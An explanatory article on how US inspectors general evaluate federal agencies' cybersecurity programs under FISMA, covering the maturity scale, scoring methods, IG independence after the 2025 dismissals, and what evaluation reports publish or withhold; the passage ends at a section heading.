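# Inspector-General Cybersecurity Maturity Ratings of US Federal Agencies under FISMA

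## What are the ratings, and who gives them?

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires that each US federal agency's cybersecurity program be rated every year. The agency's inspector general (IG), who heads its audit and investigation office and reports to both the agency head and Congress, either rates the program or chooses an outside auditor to do it. The evaluator rates the program on a five-level maturity scale, from "ad hoc" to "optimized", and judges whether it is effective overall. The overall judgment is usually public, but agencies and IGs withhold details that would help an attacker. Private companies with secrets worth stealing, including developers of the most capable AI models, might one day face similar ratings, and the federal scheme has run long enough to show how such ratings work in practice.

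The accounting firm Ernst & Young, for example, rated the information security program of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) "Not Effective" as of 31 July 2025 in *The Department of Health and Human Services’ FY 2025 Federal Information Security* (2026), a report dated 2 March. This was the sixth such rating in a row, according to *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services’ Compliance*, the public summary from the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG). HHS needed at least level 4, "managed and measurable", but did not reach it in any of the six areas reviewed. It scored level 3 overall on the core metrics, which are questions that inspectors general answer every year, and level 1 on the supplemental metrics, which are extra questions for particular years.

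The verdict concerns how HHS manages security, and only indirectly how secure HHS is. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), which contains the government's instructions to the graders, describes a level 3 agency as one that applies its policies consistently but lacks measures of whether they work. At level 4, the agency collects such measures across the organization and acts on them. An agency could therefore fail in a year with no serious break-ins. Ernst & Young audited systems from only five HHS divisions. To address the failings it found, the firm made ten recommendations, including that HHS keep accurate inventories of its hardware and software, repair known flaws within its own deadlines, and keep records of who approved each privileged account (an account with unusual powers over a system). HHS agreed with seven and disputed three.

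### The bodies involved

Several offices besides the agency and its IG are involved in the rating. The table draws on the evaluation rules in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* and the description in *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by GAO, Congress's audit body.

| Body | Part in the scheme |
| --- | --- |
| Agency head and chief information officer (CIO) | Run the security program and report the agency's own security figures |
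| Inspector general | Judges the program each year, or picks an outside auditor to do so |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the White House | Oversees agencies' security policies, issues the rating instructions, summarizes the results for Congress |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its cyber agency, CISA | Issue binding security directives, help agencies follow policy, help develop the CIO figures |
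| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Writes security standards and the Cybersecurity Framework, which supplies the areas under review |
| Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) | Developed the maturity scale with other bodies and helps OMB write the metrics |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Reports to Congress on how well agencies carry out the act; may help an IG test security controls |

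The metrics are not entirely the work of outsiders, because the agencies being rated have a say in them. The law requires OMB to consult the council of federal CIOs on guidance for the evaluations, and the councils of CIOs and of chief information security officers commented on the 2025 metrics before OMB finished them. Consulting these officials makes sense because they know the systems.

The law also assigns some evaluations to people other than the IG. If an agency has no IG, the agency head hires the auditor. For national security systems, which the law treats separately throughout, the agency head designates the evaluator. The person responsible for the security then chooses who evaluates it, and most of what follows about independence does not apply.

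A "FISMA score" may come from the IG or from the agency itself, so readers need to know which. Each agency's CIO files a separate FISMA report, with figures on matters such as software inventories and intrusion detection. The two reports can suggest different conclusions. For fiscal year 2020, which ended on 30 September 2020, GAO found that more agencies were reporting success against federal targets for managing software and detecting intrusions, but IGs judged only seven of the 23 largest civilian agencies effective. This does not prove that CIOs exaggerate, because an agency can meet a numerical target while its wider security program is ineffective.

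### From checklist to maturity scale

The scheme began as a compliance check under an earlier FISMA, the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002. That act, as reproduced in the legal publisher Justia's *Section 3545* (2013), required evaluators to test the effectiveness of security controls on a representative sample of systems and then assess the agency's compliance with the act and with related policies and standards. In practice, most of the questions called for a yes or a no. CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report* (2024) gives the example of whether the agency had provided security awareness training to its workforce. An agency that showed its staff an annual slideshow could truthfully say yes, whether or not they had learned to recognize a fraudulent email. CIGIE concluded that such answers made it hard to judge effectiveness consistently.

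The 2014 act largely superseded the 2002 one. Evaluators still test a sample of systems, but they must now assess whether the agency's policies and practices are effective, whereas the 2002 act required them to assess compliance. Evaluators could not express a judgment about effectiveness well on a yes-or-no form, so CIGIE worked with OMB, DHS, NIST and others on a maturity model.

A capability maturity model rates an organization's practices on a series of levels. At the first level, people improvise. At the second, they have written procedures, and at the third, they follow them throughout the organization. At the fourth, they measure whether the procedures work, and at the fifth, they keep improving them as conditions change. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed this kind of model in the late 1980s to help the US military judge which contractors could deliver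 dependable software. A footnote in the 2025 rating instructions that CISA published still links the federal scale to a Carnegie Mellon maturity model. Any such model assumes that an organization with disciplined habits will get good results more reliably than one that depends on talent or luck. This assumption is harder to check for security than for software, because a customer can eventually run a program to see whether it works, while a security team mostly wants nothing to happen.

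CIGIE and its partners introduced the scale in stages. In 2015 it covered only continuous monitoring, which is an agency's ongoing awareness of its vulnerabilities and the threats to it. They began there because the White House had made monitoring a priority and the change was too large to make in every area at once. Incident response followed in 2016, when OMB also arranged the metrics under the five functions of NIST's framework: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. By 2017 IGs were using the five levels in every area. GAO's *Federal Information Security* (2017), published that September, criticized OMB and the other bodies for having no plan to find out whether the new scale would give consistent and comparable results. OMB generally agreed with the report's recommendation, and an evaluation guide for IGs followed in 2018 in response, with suggested evidence and audit steps.

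IGs assessed 57 metrics in 2021. In 2022 OMB asked for only the 20 core metrics, a mix of White House priorities and high-impact security processes that it had chosen, and put the rest on a two-year cycle. IGs assessed 40 metrics in 2023, the core 20 plus half of the rest.

The revision of 3 April 2025 added a sixth function, govern, after NIST gave governance a larger place in its own framework. The new function covers how an agency's leaders set security priorities, assign responsibilities and handle risks from suppliers. Its governance questions were new, but its supplier questions moved from the identify function. OMB also chose five new supplemental metrics for that year: three on governance, one on data inventories, and one on monitoring the integrity of the agency's equipment and other assets.

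HHS's level 1 on the supplemental metrics came from those five new questions, and at least four of Ernst & Young's ten recommendations correspond closely to them. For instance, the firm asked HHS to create cybersecurity profiles (documents that compare an agency's present security with its target) and to build inventories of its data. A poor mark on a new question is less serious than a long failure to fix a known weakness. But HHS also scored below level 4 on the core metrics in every function, so it would probably have failed even without the new questions.

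OMB and CIGIE had planned a comprehensive review of the metrics for fiscal year 2026, but it does not seem to have produced a new set in time. Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026), on a small federal council, applies metrics dated April 2025 to the 2026 cycle, after a joint message from OMB and CIGIE in March.

### How independent is the rater?

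OMB treats level 4 as effective, but an IG may call a program effective at a lower level if that fits the agency's risks. This discretion makes the IG's independence more important, because an IG who wanted to please the agency could call its program effective when the evidence was open to either verdict.

IGs work inside the agencies they audit and answer to both Congress and the agency head. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) places the rules for dismissing them between removal without limits and removal only for good cause. The President may remove a presidentially appointed IG for any reason, but must first give both houses of Congress 30 days' written notice. Since 2022 the notice has had to include detailed reasons specific to the case. At agencies where the head appoints the IG, the head can dismiss the person who rated the agency, under the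 same notice rule.

The law lets each IG choose whether to hire a firm or use its own staff. Ernst & Young evaluated HHS, and RMA Associates evaluated the Gulf Coast council for the Treasury's IG. Other offices use their own staff, as the Environmental Protection Agency's did for EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026). A hired firm reports to the IG's side of the agency. Ernst & Young, for example, addressed its HHS report to the assistant inspector general for audit services. The firm does not need to please the CIO to win next year's contract, but it has a reason to keep the IG satisfied, so hiring a firm cannot make the rating much more independent than the IG already is.

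That dependence on the IG became a practical concern on 24 January 2025, when President Donald Trump dismissed a large group of IGs four days into his second term. The White House personnel office told them in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, a summary of the lawsuit that followed. Counts of the dismissals vary, probably because some include acting IGs. CBS News counted 17, and Senators Grassley and Durbin (2025) wrote to the President about firings from 18 offices. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP 2025), a think tank critical of the dismissals, counted 15 of the 25 Senate-confirmed IGs then in office. The last comparable event was in 1981, when Ronald Reagan removed all 15 IGs on taking office and later renominated five of them. Between 1981 and 2025, new presidents left IGs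 in place.

Eight of the dismissed officials sued, including the IGs of HHS, the Department of Defense and the Small Business Administration. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that the President had plainly broken the law by dismissing them without the required notice and reasons, but she refused to reinstate them. Government Executive (2025) reported that she considered the missing notice a violation of the statute, but not the extraordinary harm required for an injunction. Had she reinstated them, the President could have given notice and removed them again 30 days later. The White House had called the dismissed IGs "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

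Reyes put the remaining claims, including back pay, on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the President's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court ruled for the President on 29 June 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*), and the IGs' case then resumed. On 20 July, with neither side having won, Reyes scheduled a conference for late August, before motions for summary judgment (requests for a ruling without a trial). A further loss for the IGs could affect much more than their pay. The Congressional Research Service had warned in January 2025 that litigation might limit Congress's power to impose even procedural rules on removals, and those rules are most of the protection that IGs have.

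The Partnership for Public Service's *President Trump’s firing of inspectors general threatens government accountability and efficiency* reported that removals and resignations had left over three quarters of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant, apparently as of October 2025. The administration also withheld money from CIGIE, the council that helps write the metrics, and restored it in November 2025. Legis1, a political news service, reported that the funding gap took many IG websites offline and that some IG offices now have political appointees in management roles.

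No documented effect of the IG firings on a FISMA rating has come to light. Two of the agencies whose fired IGs sued, HHS and the Small Business Administration (SBA), later received poor ratings. An outside auditor found the SBA's program below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas for fiscal year 2025, FedScoop reported, citing the IG office. These ratings are only weak evidence against the suspicion that IG offices would go easy on their agencies after losing their chiefs, because career staff and hired firms do much of the work, and a new IG who wanted gentler grades might need a year or two to get them.

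The Pentagon's rating is less clear. In July 2026, the IG of the Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department, published *The DoW’s FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (DoW OIG, 2026) as an advisory with recommendations. The results do not cover everything the metrics require and do not fully represent the department's overall rating. The IG's office gave no reason in its public summary. It had announced the project on 3 December 2024, seven weeks before the President dismissed the inspector general.

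## How does an inspector general arrive at a maturity level?

The evaluators answer a fixed list of questions about the agency's security program (25 in fiscal year 2025) and give each answer a level from 1 to 5. They then average the levels and decide whether the program is effective. Choosing the level that the evidence supports is harder than computing the average, and their final decision can differ from what the average suggests.

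The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civil service, is a useful example because its IG published the level for every question and the reasons for it. OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) gave the agency an average of 2.49 and an overall rating of level 2, "defined".

### Collecting the evidence

An evaluation formally opens with a notice to the agency, such as Commerce OIG's memo *Fiscal Year 2026 FISMA Compliance Evaluation* (15 April 2026). OPM's auditors started earlier in the cycle, working from December 2024 to August 2025. They began two months before a draft of that year's metrics went out for comment and four months before OMB finished them.

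The auditors asked OPM to record, for each metric, the level it thought it had reached and the level it hoped to reach by the end of fiscal year 2026. They then checked the claimed levels against evidence and made recommendations only where OPM was aiming higher than the level they had given it. On patching, OPM aimed for level 2 and got level 2, so the auditors made no recommendation, although OMB treats level 4 as effective. Under this practice, an agency with modest goals can receive fewer recommendations than an ambitious agency with the same security.

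The auditors gathered evidence from interviews, observation, documents and tests. They examined 55 systems and found that 19 did not meet the government's basic requirements for keeping logs. They also found that OPM was late in testing its recovery plans for six systems, two of which it counted among its most valuable. OPM's own monitoring had found more than 740 security controls that its systems did not fully satisfy, but the agency had only 208 plans open for fixing such weaknesses. The auditors did not have time to verify the data they used from OPM's computers, but they saw nothing that made them doubt it.

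No evaluator can test everything at a large agency, so the law calls for testing a representative subset of its systems. Evaluators often use their own judgment to choose what to test. OPM's auditors warned that their hand-picked samples were unlikely to be representative, and they did not project the results onto the rest of the agency. For the questions that apply to individual systems, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) OIG picked only the agency's wide area network. This was a sensible choice because the network contains personal information and connects EPA internally and to the outside world, but good controls on it are weak evidence about EPA's other systems. For the question about suppliers, the auditors also looked at three systems that vendors run in whole or in part.

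Sampling is less of a problem at a very small agency. The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council owns no servers, only stand-alone laptops that connect through a leased service. According to Treasury OIG's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), the hired firm, RMA Associates, tested all of the council's administrative controls. For the systems that outside providers run, the firm still had to rely largely on contracts and other auditors' reports.

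Evaluators sometimes test a control live. EPA's auditors sent four emails with invented personal data, such as credit card and bank account numbers, from an EPA address to an outside one. They gave notice beforehand, and EPA staff were present. The agency's data-loss prevention tool should have blocked all four emails but blocked only one. The auditors ran this test under a separate privacy law and reported the result with the data protection metrics, but still rated the relevant item level 4. OMB also asks IGs to consider any penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in), but an IG can base a level mainly on documents, interviews and the agency's records.

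### What each level requires

OMB's instructions, as published by CISA, define the five levels in general terms and then for each metric. The table paraphrases the general definitions and those for "flaw remediation", which mostly means patching (finding known software flaws and installing the updates that fix them).

| Level | In general | For patching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Ad hoc | The agency has no formal policies and reacts to problems as they arise | The agency has not written and distributed policies for fixing flaws |
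| 2. Defined | The agency has written policies but does not follow them consistently | Written policies cover how staff find, report and correct flaws, test updates, and install them within deadlines that the agency sets |
| 3. Consistently implemented | The agency follows its policies consistently but lacks measures of whether they work | The agency installs updates on time, fixes critical flaws within 30 days, learns from experience, and runs its most critical software only in versions that the maker still supports |
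| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency collects such measures across the organization and uses them to make changes | The agency manages patching centrally, automates it for operating systems where this is safe, and tracks how well it works with accurate, reproducible data |
| 5. Optimized | Good practice is routine, and the agency keeps updating it as threats, technology and its own needs change | The agency also automates patching for applications and network devices where this is safe, and analyzes software code more deeply |

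The only fixed deadline in the patching entries is the 30 days at level 3. Level 4 adds automation and measurement but no shorter deadline. Automation often speeds up patching, and an agency at level 4 would be better able to notice delays, but it could rise from level 3 to level 4 and still take just as long to fix a critical flaw.

Evaluators generally require an agency to meet all the requirements of a level to receive it, and RMA marked each level "met" or "not met" for every question. OPM's risk management strategy shows how strict this can be. The auditors agreed that OPM applied the strategy consistently and that it calculated and ranked its risks, both level 3 requirements, but they gave it level 2 because it had not shown how it adjusted the strategy as threats changed. OPM objected that it had used threat intelligence to update its yearly security plan, but the auditors wanted evidence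 of a specific method.

A small gap can lower a rating by more than one level. OPM had policies on secure settings, such as which features to switch off, for most of its systems, but it had not established such settings for two. The auditors gave it level 1, although it was aiming for level 3. The rating is defensible under the definitions, since level 2 requires an agency to have written and distributed its secure settings. It fits less well with OMB's general advice, which encourages IGs to focus on the practical effect of a weakness rather than on whether a control is present. An evaluator who followed this advice closely might have asked how much the two systems mattered.

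OPM missed its target by the most on incident detection, where it aimed for level 5 but received level 2 because of the 19 systems with inadequate logs. It had also received level 2 on preventing data theft, because it did not yet send logs from all of its systems to a central tool for investigation. OPM complained that the auditors were penalizing it twice for one issue. The auditors replied that one metric concerns what the logs contain and the other concerns where OPM collects them. The auditors read the metrics correctly, but OPM attributed both findings to the same unfinished logging project, and the two grades were in separate functions.

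What evaluators test, or are able to test, can also limit a rating. EPA's auditors tested only up to level 4, so EPA could not have received a 5. The Gulf Coast council had no security incidents during the year, so RMA could not check whether it measured and contained them well, and gave it level 3 for incident handling.

### The 25 metrics

OMB groups the 20 core and five supplemental metrics for fiscal year 2025 into ten domains, such as "configuration management", and groups those domains into the six functions. Four of the functions have only one domain each.

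| Function | Core metrics | Supplemental metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | Security of suppliers and their products | Cybersecurity profiles; risk management strategy; roles and responsibilities |
| Identify | System inventory; hardware inventory; software inventory; management of risks to systems; automated agency-wide view of risk | Data inventory |
| Protect | Secure settings; patching; strong login for ordinary users; strong login for privileged users; control of privileged accounts; protection of sensitive data; prevention of data theft; assessment of staff skills | None |
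| Detect | Strategy for continuous monitoring; ongoing assessment and authorization of systems | Monitoring of all equipment and other assets |
| Respond | Incident detection and analysis; incident handling | None |
| Recover | Analysis of how disruptions would affect the agency's work; tests of recovery plans | None |

IGs used the same set again in fiscal year 2026. OMB and CIGIE told them to do so in a joint message only on 17 March 2026. That was almost six months into the fiscal year and two weeks before the end of the period that RMA was reviewing at the Gulf Coast council. The auditors who reviewed CIGIE itself, from 25 March to 30 June 2026, also applied 20 core and five supplemental metrics. OMB had issued a formal memorandum on federal security reporting for fiscal year 2025, but as of 9 July 2026 the White House list of OMB memoranda had no equivalent for 2026. The joint message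 therefore seems to have been the main instruction IGs received that year.

### Turning levels into a score

Until fiscal year 2022, a domain received the level that its metrics received most often. If an agency had three metrics at level 2 and four at level 4 in a domain, the domain received level 4, although the average was only 3.14. The same rule determined function levels from domain levels, and the overall level from function levels. It was simple but hid weak spots. OPM's six metrics in the identify function for 2025 were rated 4, 3, 1, 1, 4 and 4. The old rule would have put the function at level 4, even though the average was 2.83 and OPM was at the lowest level for its inventories of both software and data.

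OMB and CIGIE moved to averages in fiscal year 2023. IGs average core and supplemental metrics separately, and OMB strongly encourages them to concentrate on the core results. Its instructions include this illustration of an imaginary agency:

| Function | Core average | Supplemental average | IG's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | 2.0 | 3.4 | Not effective |
| Identify | 3.6 | 3.0 | Effective |
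| Protect | 4.0 | None | Effective |
| Detect | 3.0 | 2.0 | Not effective |
| Respond | 4.0 | None | Effective |
| Recover | 3.4 | None | Not effective |
| Overall | 3.3 | 2.8 | Not effective |

The overall 3.3 is the average of the six core averages, which add up to 20.0. The identify figure of 3.6 is the average of five core metrics at levels 4, 4, 3, 3 and 4.

Some of the other figures in this table are wrong. The supplemental figures do not match the grades that OMB lists separately for the imaginary agency. The three governance grades are 2, 3 and 2, which average 2.33, not 3.4. The single detect grade is 4, not 2.0. The recover function has only two core metrics, so its average must end in .0 or .5 and cannot be 3.4. These errors do not change the method, but they make the example a poor guide for checking a calculation.

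Each function counts equally in the overall core average, but the functions contain different numbers of core metrics. Govern has one and protect has eight, so the supplier security metric in govern counts eight times as much as the patching metric in protect. An agency that improves its supplier security by one level gains 0.17 on its overall core score, while a one-level improvement in patching adds only 0.02. Nothing in OMB's instructions suggests that this difference was intended. It seems to be a side effect of the 2025 revision, which moved the supplier metric into govern, a new function whose other metrics are all supplemental.

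Evaluators appear to calculate the core score by averaging the scores for the six functions. OPM's published core score of 2.66 and the Gulf Coast council's 3.82 are both averages of this kind. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) OIG reported a score of 3.13 on HUD's 20 core metrics for fiscal year 2025, which cannot be a simple average of 20 whole-number ratings.

Auditors differ more when they combine core and supplemental metrics. OPM's auditors averaged the metrics in each domain, then the domains in each function, then the six functions. RMA's combined score of 4.0 for the Gulf Coast council is the plain average of all 25 levels. The OPM auditors' method would have given the council about 3.9.

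OMB does not require averages to be rounded automatically to a level, because it wants IGs to consider each agency's risks, so each evaluator must decide which level an average such as 3.6 should receive. OPM's auditors appear to have used ordinary rounding. The govern and recover functions averaged 2.5 and received level 3, while the program as a whole averaged 2.49 and received level 2. A rating one level higher on patching would have raised the overall average to 2.51 and, with the same rounding, the agency to level 3. RMA dropped the decimals, so the council's 3.67 in the identify function became level 3, whereas OPM's auditors would presumably have rounded it to level 4.

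### The weighted pilot

Plain averages don't account for how some security work depends on other work. An agency cannot reliably patch computers it does not know it owns. After feedback from a working group of federal CIOs, OMB and CIGIE tried a score in fiscal year 2025 that gave extra weight to eight "foundational" metrics. These were the three on governance, the four on inventories (systems, hardware, software and data), and the one on analyzing how disruptions would affect the agency's work. The reporting system was to calculate the score automatically, so IGs would have no extra work.

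The published formula is:

(2 × average of the foundational metrics + average of the remaining core metrics) ÷ 3

Suppose an agency averages 2.5 on the eight foundational metrics and 3.6 on the other 16 core metrics. The formula gives (2 × 2.5 + 3.6) ÷ 3, or 2.87, while a plain average of the 24 metrics would be 3.23. An agency with good defenses but poor records would therefore score more than a third of a level lower under the formula than under a plain average.

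The formula gives the foundational group twice the weight of the other group, but each foundational metric counts four times as much as each of the others, because the foundational group has only eight metrics and the other has 16. A written cybersecurity profile would count four times as much as strong login for privileged users, which is hard to justify by the dependency argument alone. The formula omits the supplemental metric on monitoring assets, because it is neither foundational nor core.

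OPM's audit report gives a weighted average of 2.44 beside the plain average of 2.49. The published formula should give 2.35, since OPM averaged 2.25 on the foundational metrics and 2.56 on the other core metrics. The printed figures match a method that gives the foundational metrics less weight, counting each one twice within its own function and then averaging the functions. For the govern function, with foundational grades of 1, 2 and 3 and a supplier grade of 3, this gives 15 ÷ 7, or 2.14, as printed. Either the reporting system or the auditors seem to have used a different rule from the one OMB announced. OPM would have been at level 2 under any of these calculations.

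OMB and CIGIE do not appear to have adopted the weighted score. They had planned to use lessons from the pilot to adjust the scoring for fiscal year 2026, but RMA's August 2026 report still uses plain averages and gives no weighted score. OMB and CIGIE had already tried weighting certain priority metrics in fiscal year 2021 and concluded that a plain average came closer to the levels IGs were assigning.

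### From score to verdict

After grading the metrics in each domain, the IG considers the levels and all the testing to judge whether that part of the program is effective. The IG then makes the same kind of judgment about each function and the whole program.

The IG can rate a single domain or function, as well as the whole program, effective below level 4. When deciding whether to do so, the IG should consider the agency's mission, resources, particular difficulties and risks. OMB also lists other evidence to weigh, including recent audits, vulnerability scans, security incidents during the year, and the agency's progress on earlier recommendations.

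OMB requires IGs to comment on every metric they rate below level 4 and asks them to explain their verdict on each domain, each function and the program as a whole. The comments should cover how much risk the agency is willing to accept and whether it has compensating controls, which are other protections that make up for a missing one. In OMB's example, a hypothetical IG rates the identify function effective at 3.6 but the recover function not effective at 3.4. An explanation would be useful because the scores are so close, but OMB filled that column with placeholder text.

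RMA used discretion in its evaluation of the Gulf Coast council. The council's core average was 3.82, and three of its six functions scored below 4, two of them at 3.5, but RMA rated all six functions and the whole program effective. It explained that the council had a simple set of laptops and outside providers, that the CIO was directly involved in security decisions, and that its tests had found no failures. These are reasonable grounds for a body with so little to defend. But RMA also warned that oversight of the council's technology rested on that one CIO, whose direct involvement it had counted as a strength, and suggested that the council consider adding staff to reduce this dependence.

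EPA's overall rating must also have involved some rounding or judgment, though its auditors did not present it that way. They rated 19 of the 25 metrics at level 4 and the other six lower, so the average could not have been higher than 3.76, yet they rated the program level 4 overall. IGs at different agencies have used this freedom differently, so the same average does not always lead to the same overall rating.

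Finally, the IG submits the levels, verdicts and comments to OMB through CyberScope, an online reporting tool that DHS hosts. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) pushes agencies to automate their own security figures and to send performance and incident data in machine-readable form. The IG's part is harder to automate because much of it consists of judgments and the reasons for them.

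Inspectors general had to submit their fiscal year 2025 levels to OMB by 1 August 2025, two months before the year ended. OMB chose that date so that agencies could act on the findings in their next budget requests. It also means that a rating may not cover the last part of the fiscal year. OPM's auditors issued their draft report on 12 September. The agency responded in writing on 18 September, almost seven weeks after the deadline, and disputed four of the 13 recommendations.

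EPA's auditors discussed their results with the agency on 1 July 2025 and submitted them on 29 July. Their public report did not appear until 14 July 2026, when some of its findings were a year old. In it, they criticized EPA for not having updated its systems' security plans to include controls on suppliers. EPA had promised to finish that work by 1 October 2025, but the auditors had not checked whether it did, because the date fell outside the audit period.

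## What is published, and what is kept back?

Inspectors general usually publish an overall verdict on an agency's security, but they differ widely in how much supporting detail they release. The law requires them to protect sensitive information but doesn't list what counts as sensitive. For example, the IG of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withheld the answers to individual metrics for fiscal year 2024 as too sensitive to release, while EPA's IG published the maturity levels for all 25 metrics for fiscal year 2025.

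### What the law requires

The main rule on secrecy is section 3555(f) of title 44 of the U.S. Code, which requires agencies and evaluators to take "appropriate steps" to protect information "which, if disclosed, may adversely affect information security", in proportion to the risk. The earlier 2002 act had the same wording, which appears in OpenJurist's *44 USC 3545*. Section 3555 does not settle whether a maturity level is sensitive, or who decides if an agency and its IG disagree. In practice the agency can ask for redactions. EPA OIG, for example, told EPA to mark any passage in its final response that it did not want released and to justify the redaction.

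Other rules favor openness. IGs must post their reports online under section 420(b) of the Inspector General Act, although the FTC's IG cited that section when promising only "a public version" of its report. Each agency must also send its own yearly security report to Congress and other bodies. That report must be unclassified, though it may include a classified annex, and the agency head must put as much as practicable in the unclassified part.

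The law is stricter about national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command. OMB receives only a summary and assessment of the part of an evaluation that covers these systems, and it must protect details of their vulnerabilities when it reports to Congress. Evaluations of certain intelligence systems reach Congress only through the committees that oversee them.

Anyone can request the withheld parts of a report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records, subject to nine exemptions. The first exemption covers classified information, but many weaknesses at civilian agencies are not classified. Agencies once used the second exemption, for internal personnel rules, to withhold material that could help people get around security measures. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2011 in *Milner v. Department of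 the Navy*. Agencies can still try exemption 7(E), which protects law enforcement techniques, though it fits a routine security audit poorly. FISMA's own secrecy rule, in section 3555, is probably not enough by itself to justify withholding, because a law passed since 2009 can create an exception to FOIA only if it cites the relevant FOIA provision, and section 3555 does not.

### Who sees what

The results of an evaluation reach different readers in different amounts of detail.

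| Document | What it contains | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed findings | Particular weaknesses that the auditors found | The agency's managers |
| CyberScope submission | A level for every metric, with verdicts and comments | OMB and DHS, and the public if the IG prints it |
| Full report | Main findings, recommendations and the agency's reply | The agency, OMB, DHS, GAO and committees of Congress, and often the public |
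| Redacted or summary version | Whatever the IG considers safe to release | The public |
| OMB's annual report to Congress | The overall rating and the IG's short explanation of it | Congress and the public |

Even a full report can leave out a lot. Ernst & Young gave HHS managers its detailed list of findings separately from the full report, which HHS OIG issued in March 2026. The Social Security Administration's IG offers both a full report and a summary, but its web page for *The Social Security Administration’s Information Security Program and Practices* (2025) describes the report itself as a summary of Ernst & Young's review. The Department of Energy's IG discussed its FISMA results together with its other security reviews in a management letter, *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026).

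IGs know from a notice on the CyberScope form that OMB will publish their explanation in its report and may edit it for grammar and structure. For fiscal year 2020, OMB also published each agency's levels for the five functions then in use. GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance* (2022) pointed out that the DHS IG had explained that the department was effective because it had reached level 4 in three functions, but the levels in the same document showed only two. An outside reader could not have noticed this mistake if OMB had published only the verdict and the explanation.

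A report's markings don't reliably show whether it is secret. Ernst & Young stated that its full HHS report was solely for HHS, its IG, DHS, OMB, GAO and committees of Congress, but according to other pages of the same document, the final report will be on the IG's website. CIGIE, the inspectors general's own council, posted Brown & Company's *Independent Audit of the Council of the Inspectors General* (2026) with "For Official Use Only" on every page. The accounting firm rated CIGIE level 5 for responding to incidents and level 4 in the other five functions.

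### Four documents side by side

Four public documents show how much the released information can vary.

| Document | Overall verdict | Levels | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC, 2024, redacted report | Effective, level 4 | Identify at 3, protect at 4; no metric answers | One finding, with the name of its domain blacked out |
| HHS, 2025, one-page summary | Not effective | Core metrics at 3, supplemental at 1; no function at 4 | Only the number of recommendations |
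| EPA, 2025, full report | Effective, level 4 | All 25 metrics | Detailed accounts, including a failed test |
| Pentagon, 2025, web page for an advisory | None | None | None |

FTC OIG's *Fiscal Year 2024 Audit of the FTC’s Information Security Program and Practices* (2024) reports an audit by RMA Associates, which also evaluated the Gulf Coast council. RMA tested three of the FTC's six systems. It had one finding and made no new recommendations, because an earlier recommendation that addressed the finding was still open. The published report shows that the FTC had not fixed a known weakness, but it does not describe the weakness.

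The published text still contains clues to what was redacted. RMA rated the FTC's identify function level 3 and not effective. In 2024 that function had only two domains, risk management and supply chain risk, and RMA rated risk management level 4 with no exceptions. The FTC must therefore have fallen short on supply chain risk. That may be one of the domains whose names were redacted, though this is a guess.

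The one-page HHS summary has no redactions, but it contains little beyond the overall conclusion. It omits the recommendations and does not identify the weakest parts of the program. HHS OIG lists all ten recommendations on its web page for the same report, marks each as open and unimplemented, and expects the next update on 15 April 2027.

The full HHS report names the five divisions that Ernst & Young tested, including the Indian Health Service and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. The firm examined five systems at each. The report gives the number of divisions with each weakness but does not identify them. For example, one did not require phishing-resistant login methods, and one had no tool for continuous monitoring. Withholding the names keeps a division anonymous when it alone has a weakness, but protects much less when the weakness is common. Four of the five could not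 show that they had tracked and fixed all the sampled critical and high-risk flaws within 30 days, so an attacker who picked one of the five at random would have an 80% chance of finding that failing.

The summary also omits a problem with missing evidence that has little to do with secrecy. Ernst & Young reported that HHS's staff cuts and reorganization, which began in March 2025, had affected the department's ability to show that it had carried out key security work on some systems. This affected the firm's evaluation of the govern, identify and detect functions, so some of the low marks may reflect missing evidence as well as missing security.

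EPA's IG released by far the most detail. The report describes each of the four emails in the data-loss test, the kinds of personal data in them, and why EPA's tool missed three. That explanation would help a dishonest employee get data past the tool. EPA had planned to fix the problem by 30 May 2026, about six weeks before the report came out, but the auditors had not checked whether it did. EPA planned to finish fixing its weak controls on suppliers in October 2026, more than two months after publication.

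Because the IG published its whole CyberScope submission, readers can also see how the auditors reached their grades. At least six of EPA's 19 level 4 grades are based on the previous year's level 4 and the lack of major changes since then. They include the grades for patching, both kinds of strong login and preventing data theft. For most of these, the auditors used the term "negative assurance", meaning they found nothing to suggest that the grade was wrong. This is much weaker evidence than a fresh test, and a reader who saw only the grades could not tell which kind of evidence supported them.

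The Pentagon's web page gives the least information. DoW OIG does not state there how many recommendations its July 2026 advisory makes or what they concern, and it gives no rating, only a warning that the results are incomplete. The office was fairly open, however, about where its auditors would go next. DoD OIG's *FY 2026 Review of the DoD’s Compliance* (2025), a public memo announcing the review, lists the offices involved, including US Cyber Command, with only contact details blacked out.

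### The Defense Department and other gaps

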